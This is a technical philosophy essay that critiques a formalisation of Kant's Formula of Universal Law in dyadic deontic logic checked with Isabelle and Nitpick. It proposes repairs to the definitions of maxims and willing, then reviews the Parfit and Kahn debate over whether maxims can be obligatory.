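Korsgaard's argument needs a premise that is not among the six assumptions, namely that Bill does not believe the householder has recognised him as a murderer. If Bill did believe this, he would expect a lie, by the fifth assumption, and so would not believe the answer, by the fourth. If he thinks nobody has recognised him, the fifth assumption gives him no reason to expect a lie.

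Isabelle's proof uses only the first and sixth assumptions. Singh comments that the common-sense assumptions go unused because they are too weak to generate a prohibition against lying to a liar. This would explain why the system fails to prove that the lie is prohibited, but not why it proves that the lie is permissible, because in classical logic failing to prove a prohibition does not prove a permission. The permission has to follow from the definitions and two facts, that the murderer's own maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door. Korsgaard's argument is about what Bill believes about the householder, which neither fact concerns, so the proof does not reconstruct her reasoning even though Singh's theorem agrees with her conclusion.

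### The eight tests

To make "faithfulness" precise, Singh wrote eight tests that a formalisation of Kant's formula should pass. She ran most of them by having Isabelle search for a proof or a counterexample.

| Test | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FUL is stronger than DDL | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Obligation universalises across people | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Obligations never contradict | Fails | Fails | Passes |
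| Obligations distribute over "and" | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Prohibits actions that are impossible to universalise | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Robust representation of maxims | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Can prohibit conventional acts | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Can prohibit natural acts | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Total passed | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The first test requires a system to be stronger than DDL, so the base logic, which is DDL itself, could not have passed it. The test is well motivated, because DDL does not contain the categorical imperative, and a version of the FUL that already held in DDL would be too weak.

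Under the second test, a maxim that is obligatory for one person must also be obligatory for everyone. Singh supports it with J. David Velleman's argument that reason is accessible to everyone in the same way, so its demands apply to everyone equally. Kroy's system passes because this requirement is its central principle. Kahn, who applies the categorical imperative to each person's own maxim, would not accept the test without further argument.

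DDL fails the third test because its third condition combines only obligations that one can fulfil together. For example, take a model with worlds 1 and 2, let S = {1, 2}, and define

- ob(S) = {{1}, {2}, S},
- ob({1}) = {{1}, S},
- ob({2}) = {{2}, S},
- ob(∅) = ∅.

All five conditions hold. O{A} means that A is obligatory in the context of all worlds. If A is true only at world 1, both O{A} and O{¬A} are true.

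The fourth test requires O{A ∧ B} to be equivalent to O{A} ∧ O{B}. Singh proves that any system with this property also passes the third test. If O{A} and O{¬A} both held, then O{A ∧ ¬A} would hold too, but a contradiction is never obligatory.

The converse is also true in DDL, so the third and fourth tests are equivalent. To prove it, we first show that if A is obligatory and A entails B, then B is obligatory. By condition 5, A is still obligatory in the narrower context "A or not B". By condition 4, it is then obligatory overall either to be outside that context or to make A true, which is equivalent to B. Since A ∧ B entails both A and B, O{A ∧ B} always implies O{A} and O{B}.

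Now suppose that obligations never contradict, and that O{A} and O{B} both hold. If A and B could not be true together, B would entail ¬A, so O{¬A} would hold and contradict O{A}. Therefore A and B can be true together, and condition 3 gives O{A ∧ B}. Singh reports that her system passes both tests, but she does not explain in the article why an axiom about maxims should rule out conflicts between obligations in general.

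The fifth test requires the system to prohibit any action that not everyone could perform. Lying is an example if universal lying would destroy the practice of believing what people say. The seventh and eighth tests check whether the system can prohibit conventional acts, such as promising falsely, and natural acts, such as murder. Singh attributes her system's success on both to the practical reading.

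A system that prohibited every maxim would pass these three tests, and none of the eight tests requires a system to permit anything. In the article, only the theorems about the joke and the murderer give evidence that Singh's system permits what it should.

The sixth test differs from the first five in that a person has to judge the system's design. Isabelle cannot prove or refute that a system has a "robust representation of maxims", because no sentence of the logic states this. Singh justifies the test by her requirement that the obligation operator take a maxim as its input. Of the systems compared, only hers was built to meet that requirement.

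Singh also says that she checked the formalisation against the tests as she developed it, much as programmers write tests before the code that has to pass them. This is sensible, because it shows early when a definition has an unwanted result. But because she could revise the system until it passed, its score of eight out of eight is not independent evidence that it is faithful to Kant. Cases that played no part in its development would be better evidence, especially pairs of maxims that differ only in their goals.

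## Whether the purpose affects the verdict in Singh's definitions

The purpose matters in Singh's system only if the swindler and the joker, who tell a rich friend the same story about an inherited castle, can get different verdicts. Let C be their shared circumstances and A the telling of the story. The swindler's maxim is (C, A, L), where L is "he gets a loan", and the joker's is (C, A, J), where J is "his friend is amused".

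The definitions in *Automated Kantian Ethics* have trouble with this pair for two reasons. One concerns how they turn a maxim into something the operator O can take, and the other their condition that a maxim be well-formed. The analysis below applies to the definitions printed in the article, which may differ in places from Singh's Isabelle code.

### From a triple to a proposition

Since O takes propositions and a maxim is a triple, the predicate *prohibited* must either build a proposition from the maxim or be a new operator with its own rules. The article doesn't define *prohibited*, so any result about it depends on the definition we assume.

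The article does define one proposition in terms of a maxim and a person, namely that the person wills the maxim. The obvious candidate for *prohibited* is then that, given C, the person ought not to will it:

prohibited (C, A, G) s ≡ O{¬will (C, A, G) s | C}.

Singh defines willing a maxim (C, A, G) as C → A(s), which does not contain the purpose G. "He wills (C, A, L)" and "he wills (C, A, J)" are therefore the same proposition. Any formula built from this proposition and C has the same truth value for both maxims, so the swindler and the joker get the same verdict.

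The candidate is also equivalent to O{¬A(s)|C}, which says that s ought not to do A in circumstances C. Wherever C holds, C → A(s) is true if and only if A(s) is, and propositions that agree within a context have the same deontic status there, by the second condition on the function ob. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller verified the corresponding rule for O in Isabelle. The simpler formula uses the two-place operator on acts, which the castle example showed to be inadequate.

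Some evidence supports the candidate. Singh found that the axiom becomes inconsistent if it also covers badly formed maxims, such as eating breakfast when one eats breakfast. On this definition, prohibiting that maxim would mean that, given that I eat breakfast, I ought not to eat breakfast. DDL never makes the impossible obligatory, so an axiom that prohibited the maxim would contradict DDL.

If the candidate is right, the test depends on the goal but the verdict does not. If the swindler's maxim fails the test, the axiom yields O{¬A(s)|C}, the same formula that prohibits the joker's maxim. One bad purpose is therefore enough to forbid the act in those circumstances for every purpose. For example, a snob might read an obscure novel in order to be one of the few people who have read it. She could not achieve this if everyone read the novel, so her maxim is not universalisable. The axiom would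 then forbid her to read the novel in those circumstances, even for pleasure.

### What well-formedness requires

A definition of *prohibited* that took account of the goal would avoid this problem, but it would not help with well-formedness, which Singh defines as ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)) at every world. Suppose a maxim (C, A, G) meets this condition for a person s.

1. C → G is false at every world, so C is true and G is false at every world.
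2. C → A(s) is also false at every world, so s does A at no world.
3. Willing the maxim is C → A(s), so s wills it at no world.
4. There is therefore no world at which everyone wills it.
5. "Not universalisable" means that if everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective. The "if" part is never true, so the whole conditional is true.
6. By the FUL axiom, the maxim is prohibited for s.

The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, however one defines *prohibited*. The argument also works whether we read willing as a claim about all worlds or about one world at a time, since s wills the maxim at no world.

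Oddly, the same maxim counts as effective. A maxim is effective if s wills it exactly where the goal holds, and this one qualifies because s wills it nowhere and the goal holds nowhere. Step 5 therefore does not depend on the act failing to achieve its purpose, which is the kind of failure Korsgaard's practical reading is about.

Ordinary maxims are not well-formed in this sense. In Kant's own example, the maxim of false promising, C is "Ann is short of cash". In some possible worlds Ann has plenty of money, so C is false and C → G is true. The axiom therefore does not apply to her maxim, and it prohibits every maxim to which it does apply.

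Singh's theorems about lying and joking assume that the maxim is well-formed for every person. In that case C is true at every world, G is false at every world, and A(p) is false at every world for every person p. Isabelle's logic treats functions with the same values as identical, so only one triple fits this description. It is the maxim of doing the impossible, in all circumstances, in order to achieve the impossible. On the printed definitions, the lie in one theorem and the joke in the other must therefore be the same maxim.

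The goal can still make a difference in one way, because if it comes about at even one world, the maxim is not well-formed and the axiom does not apply. But this does not depend on whether the act would serve the goal if everyone did it.

### Signs of the fault in Isabelle's output

Nitpick's one-world counterexample to the FUL in plain DDL fits the derivation, since the circumstances hold at that world and neither the act nor the goal occurs. The only person in the model does not will the maxim there, which makes step 4 true. The counterexample is weak evidence, though, because "at every world" and "at some world" mean the same in a model with one world, so a more sensible definition of well-formedness would have allowed the same counterexample.

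The proof that lying is prohibited is better evidence, because the derivation shows why Isabelle could complete the proof without the definition of a lie or the convention of trust. The goal fails everywhere, so it fails wherever the circumstances hold. Because the maxim is well-formed, it is not universalisable.

The theorem about joking has a more serious problem. Its second assumption is that the maxim is well-formed, so the axiom implies that the maxim is prohibited, but the theorem's conclusion is that it is permissible. If no maxim can be both prohibited and permissible, the theorem's assumptions are inconsistent with the axiom.

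Isabelle did not cite the FUL axiom in this proof, which suggests that the assumptions may contradict one another even without it. A joke's goal must not require anyone to believe the falsehood. The article does not print a formal version of this condition, but suppose that a goal requires belief if someone believes the falsehood at every world where the goal comes about. The goal of a well-formed maxim comes about at no world, so it trivially requires belief. A well-formed maxim could then never be a joke, and assuming that a maxim is both would let Isabelle prove anything, including that the joke is permissible.

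Similarly, the theorem about the murderer at the door assumes that the householder's maxim is well-formed and concludes that the lie is permissible, but the axiom prohibits the lie. Korsgaard's views about jokes and about lying to a liar may well be correct, but these two theorems do not support them under the definitions as printed.

### Why the consistency check did not find it

"Every well-formed maxim is prohibited" can easily be true in a model, just as a legal code can ban everything without contradicting itself. Nitpick's result that the axioms are consistent is therefore correct.

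Under the candidate definition of *prohibited*, the FUL axiom might add little to DDL. Any maxim that is well-formed for s has circumstances that hold at every world and an act that s performs at no world, so prohibiting it means asserting O{⊤|⊤}, where ⊤ is true at every world. The axiom is therefore equivalent to O{⊤|⊤}, which means only that what is true at every world is obligatory.

DDL does not imply O{⊤|⊤}, because a model in which nothing is ever obligatory satisfies all the conditions on ob. But O{⊤|⊤} is consistent with DDL. In the two-world model that Nitpick found for Chisholm's puzzle, which Benzmüller and colleagues print in full, the set of both worlds is obligatory in the context of both worlds. An axiom with no content about promises, lies or purposes could therefore pass both of Singh's checks, which are that the axiom does not follow from DDL and that it is consistent with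 DDL.

However, the candidate does not fit Singh's report that the system excludes contradictory obligations, because the earlier two-world model in which O{A} and O{¬A} are both true also satisfies O{⊤|⊤}. Either *prohibited* has a different definition, or the test for contradictions is not quite the one the article describes.

*Prohibited* cannot mean that s has an actual or primary obligation not to do A. DDL has one-place operators for these obligations, but they apply only to what somebody could fail to do. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller verified that nothing true at all the relevant worlds can be obligatory in either sense. Since s does not do A at any world, s could not violate such an obligation, so this reading would make the axiom inconsistent. Nitpick's model shows that the axiom is consistent.

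Other Nitpick searches would have exposed the fault. One could ask for a model of the axioms that contains a well-formed maxim that is not prohibited, or a well-formed maxim whose goal comes about somewhere, but neither exists. One could also ask for a model in which all the assumptions of the joking theorem hold. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller ran similar checks on their own version of DDL. Besides testing for consistency, they used Nitpick to look for counterexamples to formulas that should not be valid, such as "if P is true, then P is actually obligatory".

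Nitpick's model of Singh's axioms is also too small to contain most of the circumstances in which people act. Nearly all of these hold at some worlds and not at others, but the model has two people and only one world.

### Repairing well-formedness and willing

Singh explains that the circumstances of a well-formed maxim do not contain the act or the goal. A strict conditional, which is true when an implication holds at every world, expresses this better. The condition should be that neither C → G nor C → A(s) holds at every world, so there is some world where C is true and G is false, and some world where C is true and A(s) is false. The breakfast maxim still fails this condition, but the false promise now meets it, because Ann can be short of cash without promising anything or getting any money.

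Even with this change, the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim. As printed, "everyone wills the maxim" means that everyone does A at every world where C holds. The new condition requires a world where C holds and s does not do A, so it is still false that everyone wills the maxim.

The proofs in Isabelle suggest a different reading, on which a person can will a maxim at one world and not at another. If Ann has plenty of money at some world and then wins the lottery, C is false at that world and C → A(p) is true for every p. Everyone there therefore counts as willing to make false promises when Ann is short of cash. The maxim also counts as effective there, because Ann gets easy money. One such world is enough to stop a maxim from being "not universalisable", so the axiom would not apply to the maxim of false promising.

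The material implication in the definition of willing therefore has to be replaced too. Mandle's account of maxims as causal laws supports using a counterfactual conditional instead, so that Ann wills the maxim only if she would promise falsely were she short of cash. This conditional would not be true merely because she is rich.

Repairing well-formedness also makes it more urgent to repair *prohibited*. Suppose we read willing one world at a time and keep the candidate definition, O{¬A(s)|C}. Any act A that the circumstances leave open can be paired with an impossible goal. The resulting maxim is well-formed and is never effective when everyone wills it, so the axiom yields O{¬A(s)|C}. If A is possible, omitting A is also an act that the circumstances leave open, so the same argument yields O{A(s)|C}. Everything that people could either do or omit would then be both forbidden and obligatory.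 This result would still pass a consistency check, since the two-world model with conflicting obligations is an example of it.

### Letting the operator take a maxim

There are two main ways to make the verdict depend on the goal. One is to add a primitive operator, not defined in terms of O, that takes a maxim and a person. The maxims (C, A, L) and (C, A, J) are different triples, so such an operator can give them different verdicts. It also meets Singh's demand that the obligation operator take the maxim as its input. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* similarly uses operators that apply only to an act done for a purpose.

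A primitive operator has no meaning beyond its axioms, and the rules of DDL do not apply to it. We therefore have to specify separately, for instance, what a person ought to do when one of their maxims is prohibited. If we add a bridge principle on which O{¬A(s)|C} holds whenever (C, A, G) is prohibited for s, the prohibition on the swindler's maxim will again forbid the joker to tell his story.

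The bridge should instead forbid people to *act on* the maxim. This suggests the other way, which keeps O as it is and improves the proposition inside it. Let On(s, M) be the proposition that s acts on the maxim M, and define

prohibited M s ≡ O{¬On(s, M) | C}.

The swindler and the joker both tell the story, but only the swindler acts on (C, A, L), so a prohibition on acting on that maxim does not apply to the joker. The proposition that O takes now depends on the whole maxim, so the verdict can change with the goal. Anyone who insists on the strict form of Singh's demand will object that O still takes a proposition.

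Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use a similar device in their version of Gewirth's theory. Their primitive relation ActsOnPurpose takes a person and a purpose and returns the proposition that the person is acting on that purpose. Another relation holds when a person needs a certain property to reach a purpose. Under one of their axioms, if a purpose is good for someone, so is whatever they need for it, which resembles Kant's principle that whoever wills the end wills the means. ActsOnPurpose has no argument for the act, so a version for maxims would need one.

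In their version of DDL, the meaning of a sentence depends on a context as well as a world, and each context has an agent. "I get some money" is therefore a single purpose that concerns Ann when she is the agent and Ben when he is. Singh's goals don't depend on context, so everyone in the universalised maxim makes promises according to Ann's finances.

### Intending a goal and achieving it

Putting the goal into the definition of willing, as C → (A(s) ∧ G), does not remove the need for a primitive On(s, M) to express acting on a maxim. A borrower whose false promise failed to get him the money would not count as having willed his maxim, and a joker whose story happened to get him a loan would behave just as the swindler's maxim requires.

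The definition needs a link between the act and the goal. It would be better to say that s does A and *intends* G, since this correctly classifies the joker who gets a loan he was not after, but it does not supply that link. Suppose the joker intends to get a loan by asking for it honestly the next morning, and tells the story about the castle only to amuse his friend. He does A and intends L, but he does not do A in order to bring about L.

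A causal conditional could supply part of the link. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (2025) adds a ranking of outcomes to causal models and defines an action as obligatory if it is the best way to achieve the goal. It uses interventions, in which one sets the value of a variable and works out what would follow. In this logic, changing the goal can change which action is obligatory. But the obligation is instrumental, like Kant's hypothetical imperatives, so if lying is the swindler's best way to get a loan, he ought, in this sense, to lie.

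Interventions would be more useful to a Kantian for describing the world of the universal law. One could set "everyone in need makes false promises" to true, let lenders' trust adjust, and see whether a promise still brings in money. This avoids Singh's difficulty that universal willing either never occurs or occurs for trivial reasons. But causation does not determine purpose, since the joker's story may cause his friend to lend him money even though he told it only to make her laugh. The link between an act and its purpose must therefore be that the agent takes the act to be a means to that purpose and does it for that reason.

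### Goals that are true at the same worlds

Intention also needs its own logic, because the usual possible-worlds treatment of mental attitudes wrongly implies that whoever intends something intends everything it entails. A dental patient can foresee pain from having a tooth filled without intending it. If intending the filling meant intending the pain, the patient would count as acting on a maxim of seeking pain.

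One solution is to relate intentions to a decision problem, which divides the possible worlds according to the options the agent is considering. Someone who wants to reach the railway station may consider going by bus, by tram or on foot. They can intend to take the bus, or to take either the bus or the tram, but not something that holds in only some of the worlds within one option. The pain at the dentist's need not be among the patient's options. In the castle example, the joker may be deciding how to liven up the evening, in which case the loan is not one of his options.

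In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that even this is too coarse. They imagine a citizen who pays her taxes to avoid legal trouble. Her monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so in every world that fits the kingdom's customs, "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are either both true or both false. The citizen knows this, but she intends only to pay, and she has no control over what the monarch does with the money. A logic of intention should therefore be *hyperintensional*, meaning that it can treat two propositions differently even if they are necessarily equivalent.

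Their own logic adds topics, so that one proposition can belong to an agent's decision problem while an equivalent one does not. It still keeps some general principles. A rational agent does not intend both a proposition and its negation, and someone who intends each of two propositions also intends their conjunction.

Justification logic applies a similar idea to obligation itself by tracking where obligations come from. According to *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023), it allows logically equivalent contents to differ normatively. It also gives finer control over the rule that if A entails B, then O(A) entails O(B), which caused a problem in the sick father case.

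Another axiom about O could not add such distinctions to Singh's system, because the embedding already treats equivalent sentences as the same function from worlds to truth values. A new operator on triples could not add them either, because the goal G in each triple is also such a function. Benzmüller and colleagues call their embedding shallow and contrast it with a deep embedding, which would formalise the full syntax of the logic. In a deep embedding, equivalent sentences could remain different objects, so an operator could distinguish them.

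In the castle example, there are worlds where the friend laughs and lends nothing, so L and J are different sets of worlds and a shallow embedding is enough to separate them. A chess player who wants to win is harder to distinguish from one who wants her opponent to lose, because their goals are achieved in exactly the same worlds.

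## The dispute over whether maxims can be obligatory, 2011 to 2026

Both ways of repairing Singh's definitions rely on maxims. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that Kant's formula should not test maxims if a maxim is a general policy. Kant's test sorts maxims into permissible and forbidden ones, and Kahn has since argued that it can never make a maxim obligatory.

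### The egoist who pays his debts

Parfit imagines an egoist who acts on the maxim "do whatever is best for me". He could not rationally will that everyone act on this maxim, so it fails Kant's test. But much of what he does in following it is harmless or good. In Parfit's restatement of the case in *Responses* (2017), the egoist keeps his promises and pays his debts to preserve his reputation, and he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. These acts have no moral worth, but they are not contrary to duty.

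Parfit calls the egoist's maxim mixed, because acting on it is sometimes wrong and sometimes not. His Mixed Maxims Objection is that Kant's formula implies that everything the egoist does on this maxim is wrong, including paying his debts. He concludes that whether an act is wrong "cannot depend on the policies on which we are acting". Under his revised formula, an act is wrong unless everyone could rationally will the universal acceptance of some principle that permits such acts.

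Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm deny that the formula has this result. According to Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit’s Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, they hold that it tests maxims and makes no direct claim about acts. On this reading, the egoist's maxim is forbidden but his repayment is not. To express this in deontic logic, let R be "the egoist repays", let E be his maxim, and let On(s, E) mean that he acts on it. O(R) and O(¬On(s, E)) are consistent, since he could repay on a different maxim. By repaying on E, he fulfils the first obligation and violates the second.

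Parfit anticipated a reply of this kind. He distinguishes the claim that what someone does is wrong from the claim that "his doing of it" is wrong, and argues that even the second claim can be false of people who act on bad maxims. For example, Parfit sees no sense in which the egoist acts wrongly when he puts on warmer clothing because that is best for him.

Suppose an egoist takes some medicine for a cold, and would still take it if someone told him that another person would die without it. Hoesch and Sticker hold that his way of acting is therefore defective even when nobody else needs the medicine. They also cite Herman's example of a reformed gangster, who feels remorse for what he was ready to do to people as well as for what he did.

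These examples are a good reason to evaluate policies, but a weaker reason to say that the egoist violates a duty whenever he dresses warmly, as O(¬On(s, E)) implies. The gangster can regret the sort of person he was without thinking that he did wrong every time he put on a coat.

### From a maxim to an act

If the formula makes no claim about acts, people cannot use it to work out what they may do. Hoesch and Sticker consider this the real challenge in Parfit's objection. O'Neill sometimes accepts this consequence and treats the rightness of acts as a secondary part of Kant's theory. Hoesch and Sticker answer that Kant often judges acts, and that in cases of murder or easy rescue, people care first about what someone does and only then about the maxim.

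Parfit's own remedy is to narrow maxims until each describes a single act in a single situation, with all its morally relevant features. This removes the mixed maxims, because "do whatever is best for me" is no longer a maxim, but the formula can no longer assess policies. In Hoesch and Sticker's version of this proposal, a maxim has the form "in situation S, do A", so an egoist and a saint who both save the drowning child act on the same maxim. Their maxims would differ if the description included the agent's purpose, as Singh's triples do.

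The solution Hoesch and Sticker prefer, which Pogge and Nyholm also support, defines permissible acts in terms of permissible maxims:

An act is permissible if and only if someone could perform it on at least one permissible maxim.

The egoist's repayment is permissible because an honest person could make the same repayment on a permissible maxim. The definition resembles von Wright's principle that an act is permitted if at least one way of performing it is permitted, except that here the ways of performing the act differ in purpose.

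Parfit objects that this would permit everything, since for any act one can invent a maxim so specific that it passes. A thief could will as a universal law that people steal the wallets of women in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. Such a law would hardly ever apply, so it would never harm him. This form of tailoring is harder to block. Mandle's counterfactual check and Hooker and Kim's rule about generality both test whether the agent really holds the tailored maxim, but here it is enough that somebody could hold it.

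Nyholm answers that maxims are by definition very general. Hoesch and Sticker reply that very general maxims tend to fail the test. If it held no matter what, the maxim "Keep your promises to friends" would require someone to lend a friend money for luxuries instead of repaying a creditor in need. Anyone might be that creditor, so nobody could rationally will this as a universal law. If the maxim holds only when nothing else of moral importance is at stake, it does not apply to this case. Hoesch and Sticker therefore require that a permissible maxim refer only to morally relevant features, though not necessarily all of them. The thief's maxim fails this requirement because it refers to strawberries, which are morally irrelevant.

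One can apply this requirement only if one already knows which features are relevant. Hoesch and Sticker say the relevant features are those that affect people's reasons to will that something happen, such as who is worse off or who needs a benefit more. On their view, the formula depends on an account of reasons that it does not supply, and a formal system would need that account as an input.

In return, their definition makes some acts obligatory without making any maxim obligatory. We can call an act obligatory if every alternative is forbidden, and an alternative is forbidden if nobody could choose it on a permissible maxim. Suppose a debtor considers reading a novel instead of paying a debt that is due. If the maxim is to read for pleasure no matter what, nobody could will it as a universal law, and if it is to read for pleasure only when nothing important is at stake, it does not apply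 when a debt is due. If all the other alternatives fail in the same way, paying is obligatory.

### Kahn on what has deontic status

Kahn (2020), in *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, argues that recent replies to Parfit fail. His own reply draws on Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* to explain how the formula can determine the deontic status of action tokens, action types and maxims. An action token is a particular deed, such as the egoist's repayment last Tuesday, and an action type is a kind of deed, such as repaying debts. We can then say that the repayment was permissible, repaying debts is obligatory, and the maxim of egoism is forbidden.

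In a note to *Maxim Tokens and Maxim Types*, Kahn goes further and says that, technically, maxims have no deontic properties. Actions have them, because of the non-normative properties of the maxims on which people perform them. For example, an act is impermissible if and only if its maxim is not universalisable. This need not rule out a maxim-based logic, because Kahn attaches the note to his own discussion of whether maxims are impermissible and explains why such talk is acceptable shorthand. In this shorthand, a maxim has a deontic property if and only if any action performed on it has that property.

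A logician could therefore keep the notation F(M) and read it as "any action on M is forbidden". The definition has to cover possible actions as well as actual ones. Otherwise a maxim nobody ever acts on would trivially have every deontic property, and so be both permissible and forbidden.

Read this way, the shorthand brings back Parfit's objection, since the egoist's repayment is an action on a forbidden maxim. Kahn's note suggests a way out, although he does not mention Parfit there. An act may have a stack of maxims behind it, each adopted on the basis of another. The egoist may have adopted the maxim of paying his debts to protect his reputation because he already held the maxim of doing whatever is best for him. Kahn says the act's permissibility depends on the lowest maxim in the stack, here the one about debts. That maxim seems to pass the test, because paying one's debts would still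 protect one's reputation if everybody did so. The repayment is then permissible, although the egoist adopted its maxim in an impermissible way.

The John Doe case needs the opposite rule, because the lowest maxim in his stack is the tailored one, which passes the test. O'Neill's solution was to test the intention behind it. Always testing the lowest maxim would permit John Doe to lie, while always testing the highest would forbid the egoist to pay his debts. A formal model therefore has to record which maxim governs which and include some condition, such as Hoesch and Sticker's requirement of relevance, that excludes John Doe's maxim from the stack.

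### Passing the test does not make a maxim obligatory

Kahn argues that even if we can assign permissibility to maxims, we still would not know which maxims are obligatory. According to Kahn, the formula makes an action permissible if and only if its maxim has a certain property, but knowing exactly what that property is would not tell us how to use the test to find out whether an action is obligatory.

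Kahn (2022), in *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test to Derive Obligations*, rejects five ways of closing this gap. The simplest is to treat every maxim that passes the test as obligatory, a reading that goes back at least to J. G. Fichte. Kahn replies that Kant tells people to act *only* on universalisable maxims, not on *all* of them. Kant also thought some choices morally indifferent, such as whether to drink beer or wine.

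Kahn (2022), in *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests*, adds an example that shows how demanding the first proposal would be. It uses 31 maxims, each of sometimes setting the thermostat to a different whole number from 55 to 85. Presumably, they all pass or all fail. If they all pass, the proposal implies that everyone has a duty to try all 31 settings.

A second proposal, which Kahn finds in Kitcher's work, distinguishes permitted from obligatory acts by the form of the maxim. If "I will help my daughter with her homework, if I like" passes the test, helping her is merely permitted, but if "I will keep my promises" passes, keeping promises is obligatory, because the maxim does not leave the matter to the agent's liking. Kahn objects that a maxim of the second form may itself be merely permissible, in which case the agent may adopt a different permissible maxim and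 not do the supposedly obligatory act.

According to another proposal, everyone wants to be happy but may pursue their own happiness only if they universalise this end, so everyone ought to promote the happiness of all. Kahn answers that the test requires an end to be universalisable, not that people extend it to everybody. Someone who wants to become a professor has no duty to make everyone a professor. It also seems permissible to promote the happiness of one's friends and family without any policy about the rest of humanity.

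### Whether a maxim has a negation

The two remaining proposals start from forbidden maxims. Jonathan Harrison suggested in 1957 that Kant may have thought a maxim obligatory if its "contradictory", loosely speaking, cannot be universalised. Herman later used the same inference to derive a duty to help others, arguing that because it is impermissible to adopt the maxim of never helping anyone, people must adopt its contradictory, which is to help some others sometimes.

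The inference looks like the usual equivalence between "obligatory" and "forbidden not to". To see what it assumes, let Ad(s, M) mean that the agent s has adopted the maxim M. In *Nary an Obligatory Maxim*, Kahn defines M and N as contradictories if, for every agent s,

Ad(s, N) if and only if ¬Ad(s, M).

If M and N are contradictories, Herman's inference is valid. "M is forbidden" means O(¬Ad(s, M)). Since ¬Ad(s, M) is equivalent to Ad(s, N), it follows that O(Ad(s, N)).

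Kahn replies that maxims do not have contradictories. Exactly one of two contradictory propositions is true, but an agent may have neither of two opposed maxims. For example, nobody floats off the floor, but probably nobody has a maxim of refraining from it either. Similarly, a sleeping woman is not stealing, but it does not follow that she has adopted a maxim of not stealing. In *Positive Duties, Maxim Realism, and the Deliberative Field*, Kahn (2017) says that the idea that maxims have contradictories presupposes an objectionable "maxim realism".

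In his most vivid example, the maxim of driving into pedestrians is impermissible for anyone at any time. If its contradictory were obligatory, Neanderthals would have had a duty to adopt a maxim about not driving into pedestrians, which is absurd because they had no cars and no concept of a car. They complied with the prohibition without doing or thinking anything, but nobody can adopt a maxim that way.

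Kahn rejects the reply that every agent either would or would not drive into pedestrians if the occasion arose, and that this disposition is the maxim. He argues that a maxim is a principle by which agents govern themselves, so they must have the concepts it contains. The reply fails even on Mandle's account of maxims as causal laws, because the absence of a law that leads a person to help others does not imply that some law leads them not to help.

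Without contradictories, only half of the equivalence holds. The maxim of never helping anyone (M) and the maxim of sometimes helping some people (N) are contraries, so nobody can hold both at once, but somebody can hold neither. If N is obligatory, M is forbidden, because whoever adopts N does not adopt M. But M can be forbidden without N being obligatory. If s has adopted neither maxim in the only acceptable world, then O(¬Ad(s, M)) is true and O(Ad(s, N)) is false.

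O(Ad(s, N)) is still equivalent to F(¬Ad(s, N)), as the ordinary definitions in deontic logic require, because "s has not adopted N" is a proposition. However, it is not a maxim, so Kant's test does not apply to it. An operator that takes maxims directly has a worse problem. We can define F(M) as ¬P(M), but defining O(M) as ¬P(¬M) requires a maxim ¬M, which may not exist.

For the borrower's maxim of false promising, (C, A, G), none of the three obvious candidates will do:

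- *Refraining from the promise for the same purpose*, or (C, ¬A, G). If this were obligatory, the borrower would have to refrain in order to get money, and someone who refrained out of honesty would not have done their duty.
- *Making the promise for another purpose*, such as calming a frightened child. Nobody has a duty to do this merely because promising falsely for money is forbidden.
- *Not acting on the maxim.* The honest borrower, the person who calms the child and the woman who is asleep all satisfy this condition. It works as a negation, but it is a proposition about the agent and not another maxim.

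A maxim-based logic can therefore easily define prohibition in terms of permission, but it can't easily define obligation that way. It can leave out O(M), treat it as a primitive with its own axioms, or apply O to propositions about what agents do with their maxims.

### Agents who have to decide

A defender of Herman can concede that people often have no maxim on a subject, and restrict the duty to those who are deliberating about it. Kahn attributes this idea to Korsgaard, quoting a passage in which she says that Kant derives obligatory ends from the formula by a "curiously roundabout procedure", in which someone considers a maxim of rejecting the end and finds it impermissible. She adds that the argument does not show any moral failing in an agent who neglects the end without thinking about it. The restriction avoids the problem of the Neanderthals, who never deliberated about driving.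 The duty of beneficence would still apply to nearly everyone, because nearly everyone at some point has to decide whether to help people.

DDL's two-place operator makes this defence precise. Let D be the proposition that s is deciding between M and N and adopts exactly one of them.

1. M is forbidden, so O{¬Ad(s, M)|⊤}.
2. A duty carries over to a narrower context in which one can still fulfil it. Since s can reject M in the context D, O{¬Ad(s, M)|D}.
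3. At every world where D holds, s rejects M if and only if s adopts N. Propositions that agree within a context have the same status there, so O{Ad(s, N)|D}.

Herman's inference is therefore valid given D, even though M and N are only contraries. To object to it, Kahn has to deny D, and he does, arguing that a deliberating agent always has more than two maxims to choose from.

In *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test*, Kahn lists ten maxims for someone who is considering whether to help at a soup kitchen. They include never helping at soup kitchens, never helping at those that serve meat, sometimes helping at some soup kitchens, helping at local ones at weekends, and helping when at least one friend can come too. Several of the ten are permissible, so he concludes that none is obligatory. He thinks this always happens, because whenever an action is permissible under one description,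 it is also permissible under some more specific one.

This conclusion requires that the agent be free to adopt one maxim *without* the other. It is not enough that both are permissible. Paying one's debts and telling the truth are both permissible, and both could be obligatory, since one can do both. Kahn argues that the agent has this freedom in the case of debts. Someone who owes money to a friend may adopt the maxim of always paying debts to friends and take no position on debts in general. If that is permissible, the maxim of always paying one's debts is not obligatory.

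Herman and Korsgaard still have a good reply, which is that a duty can require people to adopt some maxim of a certain kind without requiring any particular one. Suppose that the only ways to settle the question "Shall I ever help anyone?" are to adopt the forbidden maxim of never helping or one of several maxims N₁, N₂ and so on, each of which involves helping sometimes. By the same three steps, the agent who settles the question ought to adopt at least one of the Nᵢ. Writing ∃i for "for some i", we have

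O{∃i Ad(s, Nᵢ)|D}, but not ∃i O{Ad(s, Nᵢ)|D}.

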